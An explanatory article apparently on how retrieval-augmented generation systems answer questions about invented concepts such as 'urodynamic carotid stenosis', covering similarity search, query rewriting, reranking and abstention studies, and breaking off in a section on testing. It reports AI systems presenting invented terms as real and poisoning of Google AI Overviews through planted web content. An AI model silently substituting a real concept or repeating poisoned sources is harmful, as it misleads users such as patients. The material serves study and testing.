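# When a retrieval system matches an invented concept to the nearest real document

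## What the failure is and how retrieval-augmented generation works

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. A search program first picks out passages that seem relevant to the question from a collection of documents, called the corpus. The model then writes its answer with those passages included in its input. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the usual reasons for adding the search. Language models often get facts wrong in a confident tone, and their training data leaves out private material, such as medical records or a company's internal documents, as well as anything that happened after training ended. A search can supply the missing information, and the user can look up the passage behind the answer.

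RAG can fail when someone asks about a thing that does not exist. RAG systems commonly search for the documents closest in meaning to the question, and some document in the corpus is always the closest. The search therefore returns a document about a real thing, and the model may answer as if the invented thing and the real one were the same.

"Urodynamic carotid stenosis" is an invented concept that sounds like a diagnosis. Carotid stenosis is a real condition, a narrowing of an artery in the neck that carries blood to the brain. Urodynamic tests are also real, but they measure how the bladder stores and releases urine. The full phrase comes from *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), which recombines words from real terms to make a test set of about 62,000 concepts that do not exist. A patient could produce a similar phrase by running together two lines of a referral letter.

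### From a folder of documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits every document into short passages, or chunks, because a whole document is usually too long for the model that processes it next. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared chunks of 80 to 140 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and discarded fragments shorter than about 20 tokens.

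A second model, the encoder, turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The encoder in that experiment produced lists of 384 numbers. The system stores the embeddings in an index. When a query arrives, the encoder turns it into a list of the same length. Documentation from Elastic, the company behind the search engine Elasticsearch, requires the same model for queries and documents because lists from different models are not comparable.

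The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d}) = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{|\mathbf{q}|\,|\mathbf{d}|}$$

Here **q** is the embedding of the query and **d** is the embedding of a passage. The program calculates the top of the fraction by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The bottom is the product of the two lengths, each of which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths makes the score depend only on direction, so two embeddings that point the same way score 1 and two at right angles score 0.

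A corpus of four passages is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose each embedding has only three numbers, the first for narrowed vessels and valves, the second for the bladder and the third for everything else. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and no single number has such a clear meaning. With illustrative values, the query "urodynamic carotid stenosis" becomes (2, 1, 0) because it is mostly about narrowing and partly about the bladder.

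| Passage | Embedding | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Carotid stenosis, a narrowing of an artery in the neck | (2, 0, 0) | 0.89 |
| Aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a valve in the heart | (1, 0, 1) | 0.63 |
| Urodynamic tests of the bladder | (0, 2, 0) | 0.45 |
| Visiting hours on the wards | (0, 0, 2) | 0.00 |

For the first row the products add up to 4, the lengths are about 2.24 and 2, and 4 divided by 4.47 gives 0.89.

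The system now sorts the passages by score and keeps the k highest, which is called top-k retrieval. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) defines the retrieved set as the k items in the corpus with the highest cosine similarity to the query. This definition sets no minimum score and doesn't require a passage to be about the thing in the query. With k = 2, the model receives the passages on carotid stenosis and aortic stenosis. With k = 4, it also receives the visiting hours, which scored zero. Values in this range are common. *A Systems-Level Analysis* used 2 to 5, and *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used 5 in its main experiments.

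A query about plain carotid stenosis, with an embedding of (2, 0, 0), would have scored 1.00 against the first passage. Adding "urodynamic" lowers that score by 0.11 in this toy example. Whether a system could treat a gap like that as a warning depends on calibration, that is, on what a given score means with its encoder and corpus.

Separate encoding is another reason the stray word does so little damage to the score. In the design that Jurafsky and Martin call a bi-encoder, the system encodes the passages in advance and the query when it arrives. No model processes the two texts together, so none can compare "urodynamic" with a passage that never mentions the bladder. Jurafsky and Martin note that this method takes less computation but is also less accurate. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that processes the query together with each retrieved passage and reorders the passages,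 but reordering alone still leaves some passage at the top.

After retrieval, the system builds the prompt, the text that goes into the language model. Jurafsky and Martin's basic algorithm retrieves the top k passages, creates a prompt that contains the question and the passages, and calls the model. Their sample prompt lists the passages and then continues "Based on these texts, answer this question". The experiments in *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking* used almost the same wording, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the writer. Neither prompt includes an instruction for when the texts are about something else, though a builder can add one.

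### Searches that can return nothing

Older search engines match words, using an index that lists the documents containing each word. A document with none of the query's words scores 0, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, and the engine can ignore it. If every document scores 0, the engine returns no results. Searching the four-passage corpus this way for "Clutterine", another PhantomBench invention, would return nothing, but a similarity search would still return its k passages.

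The contrast is weaker for "urodynamic carotid stenosis", because all three of its words are real. An engine that scores word by word would return the three of the four passages that contain them, probably with the one on carotid stenosis first, since it shares two words with the query. Only a search for the exact phrase, in quotation marks, would return nothing. Keyword search is therefore a good guard against invented words but a much weaker one against invented combinations of real words.

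Engineers moved away from word matching because it can miss relevant passages that use different words from the query. A patient who types "blocked neck artery" needs the passage on carotid stenosis, but the query shares no word with the passage's title. Jurafsky and Martin call this the vocabulary mismatch problem, and embeddings are the standard solution. However, *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) found that embedding-based retrievers generalised poorly, especially to questions about rare entities. Many systems therefore keep both a word index and an embedding index. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a seven-stage pipeline that stores both from the start, so that one search can find exact matches, such as ID numbers, along with paraphrases and synonyms.

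Elastic's documentation shows how far practice has moved from returning an empty page when nothing matches. A similarity search "finds the k nearest vectors", and setting a minimum similarity is optional. The troubleshooting section covers empty results, with advice to check the stored embeddings, the field mapping, the model and the query. This advice is sensible because an empty result from a k-nearest search usually means that something has broken or a filter has excluded everything.

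EDUCAUSE Review's *The Problem with “Perfect” Answers* quotes a July 2024 message from Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington's Information School, who wrote that the problem with retrieval is that "even when something good/right doesn't exist, it always returns something". Generation adds a second problem, because the model writes without questioning the retrieved data. Shah's remark is literally true of top-k similarity search over any non-empty corpus, but it is too strong for search in general, since the same article describes librarians who expose fake citations by searching for them in an academic database and finding nothing.

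An empty search result is useful. Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helps commercial chatbots decline questions about invented concepts, and they think this is probably because the search finds no match. A system that always returns k passages never gives the chatbot this signal.

### One error in the search, another in the answer

The passage on carotid stenosis returned for "urodynamic carotid stenosis" is a forced match, meaning a real document returned for an invented query because it was the nearest one available. The search program has correctly ranked four passages by their closeness to the query, and nobody has been misled yet.

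Suppose the model writes that urodynamic carotid stenosis, also known as carotid stenosis, is a narrowing of an artery in the neck. This is a false equivalence, a statement that the invented concept is the same as the real one in the document. From the same retrieved passages, the model could have written that the documents contain nothing on urodynamic carotid stenosis but do describe carotid stenosis, in case the user meant that. This answer makes the forced match useful, since a patient who has garbled a diagnosis would probably want the nearest real one.

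A model with no search attached can also equate the invented condition with the real one, from its training data alone. A bad answer by itself therefore doesn't show which part of a RAG system failed, so anyone testing one has to record what the search returned as well as what the model wrote. A stricter search would stop the passage from reaching the model, while a better prompt or a check on the answer would stop the model from misusing it.

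In a less obvious variant, silent substitution, the answer describes carotid stenosis as if it were the thing asked about, without mentioning that the names differ. Jung and Gonen point out that users are likely to overlook the switch.

The false equivalence is hard to catch because so much of the answer is right. The description of the narrowed artery is accurate, and a link would lead to a real document that supports it. Only the claim that the two names mean the same thing is false. Shah said in an interview for AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* that source links can in some respects make a wrong answer worse, because they give it "a false sense of validity".

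### Failures that look alike

A language model can invent things without drawing on any document. The fake citations in EDUCAUSE Review are an example. They were perfectly formatted, and some included an identifier number, but nobody had written the articles. The error didn't come from a search returning the wrong document, so changing the search would not have prevented it.

Sometimes the topic is real but the documents don't contain the answer. If someone asks how surgeons treat carotid stenosis, the top passage in the four-passage corpus is about the right condition but only defines it. The system should reply that the documents don't cover treatment. Saying that the corpus has nothing on carotid stenosis would be another mistake.

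Misspellings and true synonyms are hard to tell apart from forced matches. For "carotid stenosys" or "narrowing of the neck artery", the system should return the carotid passage, and the model should treat the query's term and the passage's term as equivalent. People use similarity search for this purpose. But in a forced match, too, the query's wording is close to the document's and the score is high. The cases differ in whether the two terms name the same thing, which a similarity score does not measure. Even PhantomBench includes a mistake of this kind, since one of its supposedly invented concepts, "constantflow element", is "constant flow element" with a space missing.

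Finally, the search can work perfectly and the answer will still be wrong if the corpus contains a document that is about the right subject but false. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man manipulated Google's AI-written summaries to pass as a professional football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. Popular Science's *Study* outlines a simpler scheme, in which someone publishes blog posts full of false history and then inflates the site's traffic until the summaries draw on it. Documents that weren't meant to deceive can cause the same problem. Google (2024) acknowledged that its summaries had picked up sarcastic forum posts, with advice such as using glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

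### The idioms that Google explained

The best-known public case of a search product explaining something that doesn't exist came in April 2025 and involved AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini models write above the ordinary search results. According to Tangermann's *You Can't Lick a Badger Twice*, the author Meaghan Wilson-Anastasios first noticed that typing a made-up phrase followed by the word "meaning" would produce an explanation. When Wilson-Anastasios typed "peanut butter platform heels", the overview described it as a reference to a scientific experiment that used peanut butter to demonstrate how diamonds form under pressure.

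The best-known example was "you can't lick a badger twice", which Greg Jenner posted on Bluesky. The overview called it an idiom and said it meant that you can't trick someone a second time. Reporters then tried their own sayings. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* reports that the overview interpreted "you can't golf without a fish" as a possible riddle about needing the right equipment, and added that a golf ball "might be seen as a 'fish' due to its shape".

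These explanations mostly don't look like forced matches. A model can explain the badger saying from its words and the many real proverbs with the same shape, without a document about something else. Tangermann's article also contains two different explanations of "the bicycle eats first", one about cyclists eating enough carbohydrates and the other about learning to balance before harder skills. A model that relied on one retrieved document would probably have been more consistent. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) also observed that the results page which explained a fake idiom carried a notice that Google had found no results for the exact phrase, so the word-matching part of the product was correct.

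The closest thing to a forced match came from Simon Willison, who tried the query "A swan won't prevent a hurricane meaning" and described the result on his weblog. The overview gave a full explanation, with the swan as a symbol of something small and harmless, and linked to a LinkedIn article about black swan events and Hurricane Milton and a 2014 insurance magazine piece about coping with black swans. Willison called the links completely unrelated. They look like what a search for "swan" and "hurricane" would return if it found nothing closer. But even if the links were a forced match, the explanation didn't equate the invented saying with a black swan event or borrow anything obvious from either page.

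The peanut butter reply, which ties the phrase to an experiment, may be closer to the full failure, though Tangermann doesn't identify a source page for it. None of these reports shows which passages the model received, so an outsider cannot tell whether the search went wrong or the model invented the answer. The reports also don't give a rate, since people posted the funny answers and nobody counted the invented phrases that produced no overview. The episode does show that the product treated a phrase as real because a user had asked what it meant.

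Google's reply describes something very like forced matching as normal behaviour. The company told Android Authority that for nonsensical or "false premise" searches its systems look for "the most relevant results based on the limited web content available", and that an overview sometimes appears to provide helpful context. It called such gaps in web content "data voids" and said it had rolled out improvements to keep overviews from appearing for them. Google had made a similar promise before, and Tangermann recalls that after the mishaps of 2024 it began limiting responses to "nonsensical queries that shouldn't show an AI Overview".

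*Here's what's going on with Google's funny explanations of made-up expressions* (2025), also from Android Authority, partly defends the explanations. New expressions appear all the time, people mishear and misremember old ones, and a search engine can't easily tell a new idiom from nonsense. The article argues that it is therefore reasonable to take a phrase apart and guess what the speaker meant, and that the guesses were often decent. Google told the outlet that it shows this kind of overview only above a certain level of confidence, which it keeps adjusting. The article objects that users can't tell whether an overview reports somebody's answer or makes a best guess.

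The defence seems about right for idioms, provided the overview labels the guess as a guess, but it carries over badly to medicine. A proverb means whatever speakers take it to mean, so a plausible reading of a new one may become correct, but a plausible reading of an invented diagnosis such as "urodynamic carotid stenosis" doesn't make it a real disease.

Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, reported on October 12, 2026 that Google's AI Overviews often appear when Google cannot match a query to any page, or when the query looks like a typo. For one string of gibberish, the overview suggested "a typo or random keyboard input" and invited the user to try again, next to Google's usual illustration for an empty result. Schwartz doubts that this behaviour is new. This reply is better than a made-up meaning, but gibberish is easier to handle than an invented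 term made of real medical words, which looks like neither a typo nor random typing.

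## How an invented query becomes a confident false claim, step by step

In the four-passage example, a plain similarity search was enough to put the carotid passage first. Working systems often add more steps. A language model may rewrite the query before the search, a reranker may reorder the results, and the answering model may control whether the system searches again. Engineers added these steps because they improve results for real questions, but with an invented term like "urodynamic carotid stenosis", each can make a wrong answer more likely or harder to notice. The evidence for this is much better for some steps than for others.

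### A definition written before the search

A question rarely looks much like the document that answers it. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, therefore proposed searching with a made-up answer. Their method, HyDE (Hypothetical Document Embeddings), gives the query to a language model with an instruction such as "write a paragraph that answers the question". An encoder turns each passage that the model writes into an embedding, and the system averages these embeddings with the query's own:

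$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{f(q) + f(\hat{d}_1) + \cdots + f(\hat{d}_N)}{N+1}$$

Here *f* is the encoder, *q* is the query and the *d̂* are the *N* made-up passages. The system then looks for the real documents closest to this average.

Suppose a user asks what urodynamic carotid stenosis is. The model might write that it is a narrowing of the carotid artery that also disturbs bladder control. The term now has a definition, although the system hasn't retrieved any documents. The instruction encourages this by assuming that an answer exists, and Jung and Gonen found that models make things up more often when a question presumes that its subject is real. Some models will write that they know of no such condition, but HyDE would still embed that sentence because it has no step that checks the passage for a refusal.

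The effect on the search depends on the model's guess. In the toy corpus, the query's embedding was (2, 1, 0). If the model writes one passage, mostly about narrowed arteries, with an embedding of (4, 1, 0), the two embeddings average to (3, 1, 0). If it instead guesses that the condition is mainly a bladder disorder and writes a passage with an embedding of (1, 4, 0), the average is (1.5, 2.5, 0).

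| Passage | Original query | After a guess about arteries | After a guess about the bladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carotid stenosis | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Aortic stenosis | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Urodynamic tests | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| Visiting hours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

After the guess about arteries, the carotid passage scores 0.95, so the stray word affects the score even less than before. The guess about the bladder puts a different passage first, and the user may wrongly equate the invented condition with a bladder test.

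The made-up passage normally goes only to the search, not to the answering model, so a false detail in it can affect the answer only by changing which documents come back. The carotid passage already ranked first without HyDE, so the error doesn't depend on rewriting the query.

Adding made-up text can do more harm in a word-matching search, because that kind of search can otherwise return no results. *Query2doc* (Wang, Yang and Wei, 2023) keeps the user's query and adds a made-up passage to it. The prompt contains four worked examples and the instruction "Write a passage that answers the given query". For word matching, the system repeats the query five times before adding the passage, so that the longer text doesn't outweigh the user's own words.

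A keyword search of the toy corpus for "Clutterine" correctly returned nothing. With Query2doc, a model might guess from the ending that Clutterine is a drug and write that it relaxes the bladder. The query would then contain "bladder", so the search would return the passage on urodynamic tests. *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection* (Jaiswal, Uprety and Tiwari, 2026) reports that Query2doc added an average of 43 terms to each query. With that many extra terms, an empty result becomes very unlikely.

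A system can keep made-up text from skewing its keyword search by running that search on the user's original question. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) describes a system for biomedical questions that does this. It offers HyDE as an option but uses the text it generates only for the similarity search.

Users usually can't see any of this. Aaron Tay, who writes about librarianship, saw how a new academic search tool works internally and found that it generates document-like passages to search with. In an example from *When AI Search Makes Up the Query Input* (Tay, 2026), someone asks whether Google Scholar is enough for a systematic review, and the tool writes that it isn't before it has searched for anything. Tay notes that vendors readily display the keyword searches their AI constructs but rarely show what happens in the similarity search.

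### What false passages do to the search

Tay doesn't think this is necessarily a problem, and the argument is a good one for real topics. A passage with some errors can still resemble the right documents more closely than a short question does. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the model wrote that a song became the theme of the television series *Monk* in 2002, but the series only adopted it in 2003. The passage still named the right song and singer, which is what a search needs.

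Gao and colleagues acknowledged the errors too. They expected the encoder to filter out false details because it compresses a whole paragraph into one fixed-length list of numbers. Their results support using the method. On a standard set of web search questions from 2019, HyDE raised the encoder Contriever's nDCG@10 score from 44.5 to 61.3. This score has a maximum of 100 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

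The defence fails for an invented term. "Urodynamic" is the only word that separates the invented condition from the real one, and an encoder that drops odd details may drop it. Wang and colleagues also point out that HyDE relies on the implicit assumption that the made-up passage and the true document say the same thing in different words, but an invented term has no true document.

No published study seems to have tested HyDE or Query2doc on terms known not to exist. The nearest evidence comes from real questions that the rewriting model couldn't answer. In *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question from memory, then compared how much rewriting helped with the questions it could and couldn't answer. On the Natural Questions dataset with the Contriever encoder, Query2doc raised nDCG@10 by 2.5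 points when the model knew the answer and lowered it by 2.3 points when it didn't.

Questions asking "what" or "who" suffered more than questions asking "how". Abe and colleagues attribute this to proper nouns, which appear in most answers to "what" and "who" questions and carry a lot of weight in a search, so a wrong name pulls in the wrong documents. A question about what a diagnosis means is one of these more vulnerable "what" questions. Paraphrasing the question without trying to answer it was safer and never did worse than the unexpanded search for either type.

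The results on biomedical questions are mixed. With word matching, Query2doc helped about equally whether or not the model knew the answer. With Contriever, it lowered scores by 10.0 points on the unfamiliar questions and 1.9 on the familiar ones, although the unfamiliar group started from a higher score and so had more room to fall.

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, suspected that these methods work mainly when the model already knows the answer. For claims from three fact-checking datasets, they tested whether each made-up passage contained a sentence that followed from the true evidence. On the largest dataset, with GPT-4o-mini writing the passages, HyDE found 40.0% of the evidence in its top five results when the passage contained such a sentence and 23.4% when it didn't. Plain search found 26.8% across all claims.

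A passage about an invented concept always falls into the worse group, because no true evidence exists for it to match. The comparison probably exaggerates the harm, though, because the plain-search figure covers every claim, and the claims the model knew nothing about may be harder to search for by any method.

Ordinary rewriting can also add assumptions the user never made. In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026), a rewriter turned a question about "taking over payments" in personal finance into one about e-commerce platforms, and the search score fell from 0.83 to zero. Of the 648 finance questions in the test, about 35% did worse after rewriting and 19% did better.

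For real questions, most of the unsupported words that HyDE and Query2doc add to a query seem to do little to improve ranking. Jaiswal and colleagues found that, for an average query, 57 of the 87 terms HyDE added and 28 of the 43 Query2doc added appeared in no relevant document. Their method added only about 4 such terms, yet its ranking quality was statistically indistinguishable from HyDE's and slightly below Query2doc's.

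However, the same filter could make a forced match worse. It keeps a term if the top documents from a first search support it. For "urodynamic carotid stenosis", those documents would be about carotid stenosis, so the filter would remove the invented bladder symptoms and keep words like "artery" and "stroke". The expanded query would then be even closer to the wrong condition.

*AstroGenesis* (2026) describes a research assistant for astrophysics whose deployed version searches passages with the plain query, without HyDE. In its tests, HyDE slightly increased the share of relevant papers retrieved, from 0.920 to 0.943, when the evidence was spread over several papers, but made the ranking worse when the task was to find one particular paper. Looking up a named condition is more like finding one particular paper, so the plain query seems the better default there.

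Tests that score a complete system's final reply don't separate the effect of query rewriting from that of the search or the answering model. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) scores replies to requests that a system's documents cannot answer. *Investigating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (2025) compared several configurations on those requests and on a harder set of its own, and no single configuration did best on both.

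### Better rankings and more distracting passages

The search now returns its forced match, and the next question is how likely that passage is to draw an answer out of the model. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, developed a way to measure this. They gave a model a question and one irrelevant passage, with instructions to answer from the passage or, if it didn't contain the answer, to output "NO-RESPONSE". The distracting effect of passage *p* for question *q* is

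$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

If the model gives "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.9, the passage has a distracting effect of 0.1. If the probability is only 0.2, the effect is 0.8, and the model will probably answer from a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Measuring this takes little compute because the model only has to process the prompt.

Amiraz and colleagues used the score to compare passages for the same question, because a model sometimes ignores the passage and answers a real question from memory. The score has a more direct meaning for an invented query, which has no correct answer to remember, so anything other than "NO-RESPONSE" is a mistake under these instructions.

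The experiments used about 4,700 questions from four public datasets, Natural Questions, PopQA, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The passages came from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and a separate model helped exclude any that contained or implied the right answer. The readers were seven open models from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Distracting-effect scores were strongly correlated across the models, so a passage that misled one tended to mislead the others.

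Irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking were more distracting than those further down. When Amiraz and colleagues used a reranker to reorder the top 20 results, the average distracting effect of the irrelevant passages in the first few positions increased. They also confirmed an earlier finding that stronger retrievers return more distracting irrelevant passages than weaker ones.

They explain that an irrelevant passage ranks at the top because it looks relevant, and the features that raised its rank can also mislead the reader. A reranker is a stricter test, so an irrelevant passage that passes it is even more convincing. In one of their examples, the question is about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth, and the distracting passage gives the date for his son Robert Todd Lincoln. Like the carotid passage, it is true, contains a similar name and gives the right kind of fact.

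Strong retrievers can still be a good choice. For a real question, a better retriever is more likely to find the passage with the answer, and that benefit may easily outweigh the harm from more convincing mistakes. An invented query has no right passage to find, so a better retriever only makes the mistakes more convincing.

None of the test questions was invented, though. Amiraz and colleagues removed every question for which the search had found no relevant passage, because some of their experiments required a relevant passage. The pattern probably carries over to invented questions, since a forced match is by definition the passage that looked most relevant, but the effect could be much larger or smaller. A reranker that processes the query and the passage together might give "urodynamic" more weight than a plain similarity search does. In the toy corpus even that wouldn't help much, because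 no other passage fits better.

### Why the model may treat the name as familiar

The answering model now has the question and a passage about carotid stenosis in its prompt. Whether it declines to answer may depend partly on an internal signal of familiarity. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal with sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of these features indicated whether the model recognised a name, such as that of an athlete or a film.

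By changing the strength of these features, Ferrando and colleagues could make a model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent facts about unknown things that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The autoencoders came from the base model, before its training as a chatbot, yet the features they identified also controlled refusals in the chatbot. The researchers suggest that chat training repurposes an existing mechanism.

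Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The mechanism distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar names, which determines whether the model answers a factual question or says it doesn't know. A review of the paper describes refusal as the default, which "known entity" features switch off for a name like Michael Jordan. But the model can recognize a name without knowing the fact the user wants. The review's example is the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal anyway. Anthropic calls these cases "misfires" and identifies them as one cause of hallucinations.

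A retrieved passage with a similar name might cause the same kind of misfire, though this is a hypothesis. Two of the query's three words are "carotid stenosis", a common medical term that the passage repeats next to a list of facts. If the known-entity features respond to those two words, they could switch off the refusal even though the model has no information about the full phrase.

Researchers could test this by recording the features for the query alone, then with the carotid passage, and then with the passage on visiting hours. The hypothesis would gain support if the carotid passage strengthened the features and if weakening them brought the refusals back. It could also fail, because the known-entity research is about what a model remembers from training, and the model may handle facts supplied by a retrieved passage differently.

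A simpler explanation, which needs no special features, is that the prompt tells the model to answer from the retrieved texts, and models tend to follow texts even when the texts are wrong. When Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) put common misconceptions into the retrieved text in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, a standard RAG system answered only 15.0% of the questions correctly. They designed this test as a worst case, and the questions were about real topics.

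Chen and colleagues had some success making the model check for conflicts. On a separate set of 2,250 questions with altered passages, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 63.0% with ordinary RAG and 73.5% when told to override text that contradicted established facts. It scored 78.1% when it had to write down both the answer the text implied and its own answer, compare them and resolve any conflict.

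This kind of check may miss a forced match. The carotid passage is true and consistent with the model's knowledge of carotid stenosis. If the model's own answer also describes carotid stenosis, the two answers match and the check detects no error. The conflict is between the passage and the question, so a useful check has to compare those two.

The confident tone probably comes from the passage as well. A medical reference text defines a condition in plain statements, and an answer that paraphrases it will sound equally certain.

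### Whether searching helps or hurts

A model can also make up a definition without searching, so to see whether search adds errors, it is useful to compare the same model with and without it. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for nine models in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*.

The test set contained 1,188 questions, about half of them answerable. The rest were about things nobody knows, contained a false premise or left out necessary information. With the search tool on, a model could search an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia up to ten times per question, using an embedding-based retriever. Another language model judged whether replies to the answerable questions were correct and whether replies to the unanswerable ones abstained. Expressing uncertainty or pointing out a problem with the question counted as abstention.

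Search raised the models' average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered their abstention rate on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper's headline figures, a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss, are these changes relative to the starting values.

False-premise questions are the closest of the three types to invented queries. Average abstention on them fell from 69.6% to 60.7%, but the models differed widely.

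| Model | Abstention without search (%) | Abstention with search (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes3-3B | 83.4 | 33.7 | −49.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.7 | 64.2 | −13.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4 | 61.1 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4 | 62.7 | −5.7 |
| o4-mini | 65.3 | 60.0 | −5.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 67.9 | 65.3 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69.3 | 68.2 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Think | 63.5 | 65.1 | +1.6 |
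| Kimi-K2 | 63.2 | 65.8 | +2.6 |

Hermes3-3B, a small model with 3 billion parameters, accounts for more than half of the drop. Without it, the average falls from about 67.8% to 64.1%. Without the other 3-billion-parameter model as well, the average falls by only about 2.4 points, from 66.4% to 64.0%. Two of the remaining seven models abstained more often with search than without it.

Differences this small are hard to interpret. The false-premise category has 365 questions, only about half of them unanswerable, so a change of two percentage points is about four questions. The automatic judge also agreed with human annotators only 84% of the time. The results show that search can make a small model much worse at declining false-premise questions. For the larger models, they are consistent with either a modest loss or almost no effect.

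The questions also differ from invented queries because they ask about real things, so a relevant article can correct the false premise. One of the paper's examples is "How many eggs do tigers lay?", and a good article about tigers will say that they give birth to cubs. An article on carotid stenosis won't say that "urodynamic carotid stenosis" doesn't exist, because its author had no reason to mention a condition that nobody had thought of.

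Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none, which they call negative evidence. The six models in this analysis abstained 16–20% of the time when a search returned only supporting documents, and 89–99% of the time when it returned only negative evidence.

These were whatever documents the searches found, so the questions in the two groups may have differed in other ways, and some may have been easier to recognise as unanswerable. Still, the gap is very large. Negative evidence was also scarce, making up only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions. People write about what they know, and there will usually be no negative evidence about a newly invented term.

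Xie and colleagues tried to supply some by adding ten artificial documents per question to the corpus. Average abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search ranked the new documents low or other documents outnumbered them. In any case, nobody could write such documents in advance for every invented term a user might type.

Changing the instructions worked better. Telling the models that abstaining was acceptable raised average abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%, and adding examples of good abstentions raised it to 63.4%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two points in both cases. So at least part of the problem is that the models weren't told they could decline.

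Earlier questions in the conversation also mattered, because GPT-4o-mini was less likely to decline an unanswerable question after several answerable ones. A patient would create this situation by asking a few ordinary questions about a referral letter before asking about the garbled diagnosis.

Jung and Gonen take a more favourable view of web search, which often seemed to help commercial chatbots decline questions about invented concepts. But they say this informally when discussing the paper's limitations, and give no counts or comparison with search switched off. They add that a chatbot may still invent an explanation for a rare real term when the search returns some results, and that many sensitive settings, such as health care, may not allow web search at all.

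Web access alone can't explain the disagreement. Xie and colleagues also tested six of their models with live web search, and average abstention across all the unanswerable questions was 46.5%, compared with 50.2% with the current copy of Wikipedia. With a noisy web collection that excluded Wikipedia pages, it was 50.1%. Xie and colleagues suggest that consistently poor results may help a model notice that a question has no answer. That would fit Amiraz and colleagues' finding that wrong passages do the most damage when they look most relevant.

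The two accounts are compatible if the deciding factor is whether the search can show that nothing matches. A web search for an invented name may show this, but Xie and colleagues' main experiments used a similarity search, which always returns results. Most of their questions were also about real things, for which even a word-matching search would have found plenty of pages.

The signal also has to reach the model and affect what it writes. Google's AI Overview explained the fake idiom even though the results page carried a notice that there were no results for the exact phrase. The model probably matters too, since the commercial chatbots that Jung and Gonen describe are likely much more capable than Hermes3-3B.

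If this reading is right, search should help most with an invented word like "Clutterine", provided that no rewriting step has added words to the query and the system reports the empty result to the model. It should help least with "urodynamic carotid stenosis" in a similarity search over medical texts, where every result is a real document about a related topic. A direct test would give the same models the same invented terms with no search, with a search that can return nothing, and with a similarity search that always returns a fixed number of passages.

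## How to test a system with invented queries

To test a RAG system for false equivalences, a tester needs invented terms, a corpus for the system to search and a way to score the replies. Jung and Gonen worked out most of how to invent the terms and score the replies for PhantomBench. Their benchmark has no corpus because they asked 23 language models about invented terms without giving them anything to search. A tester can follow their method and add the search.

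### Building the terms

The invented terms should look like something a user might type. Jung and Gonen started from 17 collections of real names, including medical terms, science glossaries, English legal terms and events listed in Wikidata. For technical terms, their program replaces half of the words with words from elsewhere in the same collection. This could turn a real diagnosis such as "asymptomatic carotid stenosis" into "urodynamic carotid stenosis". The program also makes new words by joining the start of one word to the end of another, without splitting common prefixes or suffixes. For example, it combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", which replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry". For events, it attaches a rarer phrase to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner".

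Across seven open models, Jung and Gonen found more false answers for invented terms that a language model rated as more natural, and for terms closer to the real one they came from. The correlations were only about 0.2, but they were in the same direction for every model. A test full of clumsy terms would therefore probably make a system look safer than it is.

Two fluent English speakers rated a sample of the invented terms about as plausible as rare real ones. However, they hardly agreed on plausibility (0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and neither was a specialist. For a medical system, a clinician should read the list.

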